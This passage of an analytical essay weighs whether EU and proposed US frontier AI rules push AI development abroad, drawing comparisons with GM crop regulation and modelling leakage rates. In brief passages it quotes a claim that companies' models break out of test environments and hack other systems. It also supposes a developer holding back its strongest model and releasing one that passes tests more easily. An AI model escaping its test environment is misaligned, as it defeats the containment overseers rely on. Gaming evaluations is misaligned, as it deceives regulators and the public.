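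EU GMO law covers imports, so companies that sell in the EU cannot avoid it by producing abroad. The AI Act takes a similar approach to copyright. Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever they train the models.

The case doesn't establish that Stability AI trained abroad to avoid British copyright law. The company had another good reason to do so, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. OpenAI has told the British government that copyright rules affect where companies train models. It was arguing for looser rules at the time, so its statement calls for some caution, but the incentive it described is real.

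In the terms used for GM crops, the findings can be classified as follows:

| Case | What changed | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, venture capital | Fewer American-led deals in the EU | Suppression; some capital possibly relocated |
| GDPR, apps | A third of apps withdrawn, new apps halved | Suppression |
| GDPR, cloud computing | Less data stored and processed | Suppression of some data use |
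| AI patents, 2018–22 | Smaller share of US inventors on EU applicants' patents | No sign of relocation |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nothing | Threat only |
| Meta, 2024 | Multimodal models kept out of the EU | Redirection; some European work possibly suppressed |
| Apple, 2024 and 2026 | AI features delayed in the EU | Redirection, mainly of sales |
| Anthropic, 2026 | New offices in Europe | Expansion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in California | Headquarters stayed | No relocation |
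| Stability AI | No evidence of training in Britain | Relocation possible, motive unproven |

Large companies have withheld products more readily than they have moved laboratories, perhaps because withholding a product is cheaper and easier to reverse. It also puts pressure on regulators, because customers notice a missing feature sooner than they would notice that a research team had left.

### Austria's offer to Anthropic

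In June 2026, Austria argued that predictable rules might attract companies driven away by unpredictable ones. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

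After US curbs on AI access, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission to propose exploring the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain whether he meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or something else. Aaj TV's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

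The letter shows what one government wanted, but there is no sign that a company moved because of it. Pröll was responding to Europe's loss of access, not to any complaint from Anthropic about American law. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* quotes his view that a technology Europe can use only with permission "is a dependency". Even if Anthropic had accepted, we could not have attributed the move to European law alone, because Pröll was also offering money.

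The Recursive, a technology news site, found the proposal somewhat ironic because critics had long expected European law to keep AI companies away. It also noted that Washington lifted the restrictions within weeks, and that a company in Europe would still depend on American cloud providers and on chips whose supply the United States could restrict. A sceptic in an earlier German debate about bringing Anthropic to Europe told DW that the company could not simply "pack their cases and jump on a plane".

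Still, the American order illustrates a risk for companies in a country with few AI rules. Anthropic lost access to its foreign customers overnight, without the years of warning that the EU gave before the AI Act applied. If Washington issued such orders often, developers might come to value a stricter country with steadier rules, provided they could get enough chips there.

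## Whether one jurisdiction's AI safety rules would leak or spread

Apple and Meta kept products out of Europe but left their laboratories where they were, because the rules they objected to covered products for European customers. A government that wants safer frontier AI can regulate sales, as those rules did, or limit development itself, which is much more likely to push work abroad. The EU's AI Act mainly sets conditions for reaching European customers. One of the American bills from late 2026 would also limit development.

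### What the AI Act applies to

Under Article 2 of the AI Act, the duties on general-purpose models apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or where the model was trained. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model normally counts as general-purpose, and is therefore covered, if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider must document how it built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must also test for and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the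 model from theft. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

Article 2 of the Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. GMO law similarly exempts closed laboratories from its rules on release.

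The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes that companies got more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but that the duties on general-purpose models were not postponed. The amended *Article 113* and the European Commission's guidelines give these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
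| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models that reach the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must also comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the uses the Act lists |

The Commission can now restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026,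 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He did not announce that it would do so.

### Moving the training or giving up the customers

Suppose a developer in Paris trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and offers it in France, so the stricter duties apply. The next year it trains a new model in a rented data centre in Texas and changes nothing else. The same duties apply because the new model is also on the French market. If the developer moved its researchers and headquarters to Texas as well, it would keep those duties and also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

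A developer can avoid the rules by withholding its model from Europe. If European customers bring in €400 million in profit a year and compliance costs €50 million, it will comply. If they bring in only €30 million, it will earn more by blocking European users and selling to everyone else. Its researchers can stay in Paris and work on models for customers abroad, just as BASF's scientists in Ghent worked on crops for American farmers.

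Fines can change this decision. With a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the developer could be fined €600 million, more than a year's profit from Europe even in the better case. A company that doesn't know what regulators will accept might therefore stay out of Europe even if compliance is cheap. The long wait for GM crop approvals had a similar effect on seed companies.

In all these cases the developer still trains the model. The AI Act can make companies take more care in testing the models they want to sell in Europe, but it removes little frontier training from Europe, so little training can leak to other jurisdictions.

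### Models that stay inside the company

Even if a developer doesn't sell a model, the Commission counts using it internally as placing it on the market if the work is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The rules would therefore cover a model that sorts a company's European job applicants. They would probably not cover a model that a company in San Francisco uses only to design its next model, at least until the company sells something that depends on it.

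Many cases fall in between. For example, an unreleased model might write most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe, and it is unclear whether that makes the model essential to the chatbot. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Commission can learn of some models before their release, because a provider must notify it within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 operations, or after it becomes clear that the model will. According to PPC Land, the Commission also considers that a model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the main stage of training. But a company that never puts a model on the EU market is not its provider under the Act, so these duties don't apply to it.

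This gap matters more for AI than for crops. A GM potato can do little harm while it stays in a closed greenhouse, but an AI model can do harm before anyone has sold it. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, says in her office's statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that AI companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

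Strict rules on release could widen the gap. A developer might keep its strongest model for its own research and sell a weaker one that passes the tests more easily. Some of the risk would then move from a regulated activity to an unregulated one, without anything moving to another country.

### The forecast of a Brussels effect

In 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted that parts of the Act would spread, with some companies following the rules outside Europe and some governments copying them. The paper built on Anu Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect.

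They were most confident that the rules would spread through American technology companies that sold high-risk systems, which they put at 5–15 percent of the EU's AI market. Their examples were medical devices and some software for managing workers. They expected less spread for credit scoring and many government uses, because those markets are more regional. The proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, but they noted that legislators might add some, and legislators later did.

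Their main prediction can't be tested yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. For general-purpose models, the early signs are mixed. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, though companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. Meta and Apple have withheld products from Europe. But if a developer tests a model to satisfy the EU and then sells it worldwide, its American customers also get a tested model.

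Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy European rules. They also considered a "California effect", in which California's AI rules would influence federal ones. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The bill Jacobs and two colleagues are sponsoring would require all three nationwide. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out its law to matter worldwide too.

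These laws resemble the AI Act, but that doesn't prove the Act inspired them. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing safety policies when California passed its law, so legislators may have started from what the companies were doing. Europe could have influenced the companies, the companies could have influenced Europe, or both.

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast looks weakest in its claim that the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter rules than the EU. By December 2026 Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills, one of which would require government approval before release. The AI Act has no such requirement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that this bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. None of the bills is law, so the forecast could still prove right about legislation.

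American influence has also worked against regulation. According to Abiri, the Trump administration pressed allies to deregulate and threatened to leave international AI agreements. Abiri also cites Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, who predicted in 2025 that AI rules would mostly differ from country to country, with occasional harmonisation. So far their prediction fits events better than a general Brussels effect does.

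### Why AI services are easier to separate than grain

Bradford's argument depends on how hard it is for companies to serve strict and lax markets differently. Keeping GM and conventional grain apart is expensive, and traces of GM grain still get through, which helps explain why Monsanto shelved its GM wheat.

An AI company can switch its service off in one country and leave it running in others. Apple could keep its new assistant off European iPhones, and Anthropic could cut off every user outside the United States at once. The only large cost is lost sales. Developers can therefore threaten to leave a market more credibly than grain exporters can, which weakens the Brussels effect.

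Selling a different model in each market is much harder. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", where a company changes something basic at the start of development and then maintains two versions. Suppose following a rule about training data for all its customers would cost a developer $100 million, while training a second model just for Europe would cost $500 million. If the developer wants to stay in Europe, it will follow the rule everywhere.

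How far a rule spreads therefore depends on what it requires:

| Requirement | Can a developer meet it only for Europe? |
|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Not really, if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Protecting a model from theft | Not really, because a stolen copy works anywhere |
| Leaving out some training data | Only by training a second model |
| Labels, warnings or missing features | Usually, by checking where the user is |

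Siegmann and Anderljung likewise thought requirements on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity were particularly likely to spread. These requirements matter most for safety, so a developer that stays in the European market may extend the rules' main benefits to people outside it.

Models that anyone can download are more like seed. Meta's licence barred EU-based companies from using some of its models, but Meta couldn't switch off copies already on other people's computers.

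### A worked case of leakage

A limit on development carries a greater risk of leakage than a rule about sales. Suppose the world does 100 units of frontier training a year, 70 of them in one country. That country cuts its training by 30 percent, or 21 units. If none of that work moves abroad, the world total falls to 79 units. If the leakage rate is 25 percent, other countries add 5.25 units, and the total falls to 84.25.

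The same rule would achieve much less in a country with 5 percent of the world's training. Training there would fall by 1.5 units, and at the same leakage rate the world total would fall by about 1.1. The EU, with less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, is closer to this case. Conditions on sales could have a much larger effect. If the developers responsible for 80 of the 100 units wanted European customers, a testing requirement could apply to models from most of the world's frontier training.

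The amount of training is not the same as the risk. Suppose the work that moves is more dangerous in its new location, because the developers there are less careful. Then:

Reduction in risk = cut at home × (1 − leakage rate × relative risk of the leaked work)

If the leaked work is four times as risky, the 5.25 units abroad add as much risk as the 21 units at home removed, and the gain vanishes. This happens whenever the leakage rate multiplied by the relative risk equals one, however large the country is. The 30 percent cut by the country with 70 units would have these effects at other leakage rates:

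| Leakage rate | Where the rate comes from | Fall in world training | Relative risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Average in models of climate policy | 18.1 units | 7.1 times |
| 24% | Upper limit for field trials, allowing for the length of EU notifications | 16.0 units | 4.2 times |
| 62% | The same limit without that allowance | 8.0 units | 1.6 times |
| 100% | Every run moves to rented chips abroad | None | No gain to cancel |

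None of these rates was measured for AI. Developers can move training more easily than most factories can move production, which suggests a high rate. But suitable data centres are scarce and slow to build, which keeps the rate down at first. A limit might therefore cause very little leakage in its first year and much more by its third.

If frontier training doubles every nine months, as sales of AI computing power do, a cut of 15.75 percent would delay it worldwide by only a little over two months. That delay could still be worth having if developers spend the time on safety.

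### Would a limit hand the lead to a rival?

A common objection to unilateral limits is that they let a less careful rival take the lead. In the United States, people usually have China in mind. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance, who warned the 2025 AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. He also quotes OpenAI, which warned the US government that year of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

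The objection could be right even if the leakage rate were zero. If the leading country is six months ahead and a limit slows it to 70 percent of its former pace while its rival carries on as before, the leader loses 0.3 months of its lead every month. The rival draws level after 20 months, even though no chips or researchers have moved there.

But losing the lead would make the world less safe only if the rival is less careful and being first matters. Being first matters a great deal if the first country to build a very powerful system can stop everyone else from catching up. It matters much less if a second country builds one a few months later and the two are then roughly equal.

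Under the policy that follows from this objection, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", governments give up safety oversight to win the race. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security is the goal, but disputes three assumptions behind the policy.

The first assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If advantages disappear that quickly, a country that drops its safeguards gains only a few months. Stanford HAI's later figure, for March 2026, supports his point.

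Abiri also denies that regulation slows innovation much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. The evidence for this is weaker, given what happened to investment in European start-ups after the GDPR.

Third, he disputes the assumption that speed makes a country safer. He expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually it could lead governments to deploy systems that nobody can control. Because AI capabilities spread quickly, a country that races ahead also supplies its adversaries.

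Abiri thinks a lead of a few months isn't worth much risk, but someone who believes that being first is decisive could conclude from the same small gap that even a mild slowdown could lose everything. More data on how models compare won't resolve this disagreement, which is about what happens after someone wins.

Fast diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If dangerous capabilities reach everyone within months, a country that limits itself can't keep them out of the world for long either. His argument works best for safeguards that barely slow development, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, and less well for a limit on development itself.

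But diffusion could also make a limit more effective than the 20-month example suggests. Followers learn from the leader's published methods and downloadable models, so they may slow down when the leader does. A rival that depends heavily on copying could catch up but would struggle to get ahead. In that case the leakage rate could be negative, because cutting research in the leading country would reduce progress elsewhere.

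### Genetically modified crops as a warning

Andrew Grotto compares genetic modification with AI directly in *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*. He begins by describing genetic modification, without naming it, in terms that also fit AI. American companies and government money paid for most of the research, and its supporters promise longer lives and less poverty. Most scientists and policymakers consider its products safe, but some commentators warn that careless use could cause a global catastrophe. Science fiction has long treated it as a villain.

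The comparison is a useful warning to AI companies that expect expert approval to be enough. EFSA's favourable opinions on GM crops did not persuade European governments or supermarkets.

AI companies may also suffer from mistakes made abroad if people react to them as they did to the invented foreign scandals in O'Brien-Udry and Pratt's experiment. A careful developer would then have a commercial reason to want safety rules in other countries too.

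The comparison is weaker because some of the people worried about AI work in the industry. The companies that sold GM crops insisted they were safe, and the opposition came mostly from outside the industry. In 2026 the heads of a leading AI company are asking for limits, and Don Beyer, one of the congressmen behind the new American legislation, speaks of a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Europeans also lost little by refusing GM food because conventional food was just as good. A country that refused frontier AI might give up much more, so public rejection alone is less likely to keep the technology out.

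Europe's treatment of GM crops is better evidence of how a precautionary system can get stuck than of whether precaution is justified. After years of deadlocked votes, companies left the market even though no one had decided they should. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it requires approval but never says what evidence would be enough.

### The American bills

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In 2025, by contrast, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban never became law.

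The bills differ in what they regulate:

| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models | Likely way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Little reason to try |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | Keep the model for internal use |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | Move development abroad |

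The last column is an inference from how each bill works, and much would depend on the final wording. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, mostly regulates the release of models. If it covers every model offered to Americans, a developer couldn't avoid it by training in the Gulf. Few developers would give up the American market, so this bill should cause little relocation. It would slow the release of new models more than their development, so the objection about losing the lead is weaker against it. But a company waiting for approval could keep using its model internally.

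The SAFE AI Act, from Beyer, Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would have evaluators test models before companies deploy them, even for internal use. It would also let a Commerce Department agency require companies to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. Hashim and colleagues believe the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

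These growth limits are the part of the American proposals most likely to leak. They would apply to development itself, in the country with most of the world's AI computing power, so the case with 70 units is a rough guide. At a leakage rate of 25 percent, the global reduction would be three quarters of the American one. If developers moved abroad everything the law stopped them from doing, there would be no global reduction.

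Timing could make leakage worse. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and in that time a developer that wanted to leave could build most of a data centre abroad. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would apply almost immediately, so developers would have less time to move and would find it the hardest part of the bill to escape.

Abiri's reply to the race argument supports some parts of the SAFE AI Act better than others. Government testing and liability for harm need not slow American developers much, and they could prevent accidents that would set the whole industry back. The growth limits, however, are meant to slow developers down. Supporters of the limits have to show that a rival would also slow down, that a smaller American lead would be tolerable, or that the danger is great enough to accept the loss.

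All three bills would let states go further, which could cause leakage inside the country. A California limit on training would be easier to escape than a federal one, because much of the computing is already in other states and researchers can move from San Francisco to Austin without a visa. A state that wants to act alone would do better to regulate the models offered to its residents.

### Limits that developers agree on together

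OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different way to avoid losing the lead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable "superintelligence becomes relative to people". They still consider it imperative to build smarter AI and write that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on the limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability.

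A shared limit should leak less because fewer developers are left outside it. In the case with 70 units, the other countries had to expand their 30 units by 17.5 percent to take over 5.25 more. Suppose developers with 90 of the 100 units agree to cut their training by 30 percent, or 27 units. If the developers with the other 10 units can again expand by only 17.5 percent, they add 1.75 units, and the leakage rate falls from 25 to about 6.5 percent.

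Limits on capability would also apply to the model itself, so they could cover models that a company never sells. They would affect the most advanced developers first. A follower could carry on until it reached the same limit, so the leaders would lose some of their lead, but nobody who had signed the agreement could overtake them.

The difficulty is that some developers may not sign, or may sign and cheat. Breaking a promise is easier to hide than moving a laboratory, and competitors can't inspect a company's unreleased models. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because a limit that binds its rivals makes it safer for OpenAI to slow down. That doesn't make the proposal bad, but other developers have reason to want independent checks on compliance.

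Governments could reduce leakage by limiting the outsiders' access to chips. The United States already does this to China, though smugglers partly evade the controls. If the outsiders in the example could double their training with smuggled or domestically made chips, they would add 10 units, and the leakage rate would rise to 37 percent.
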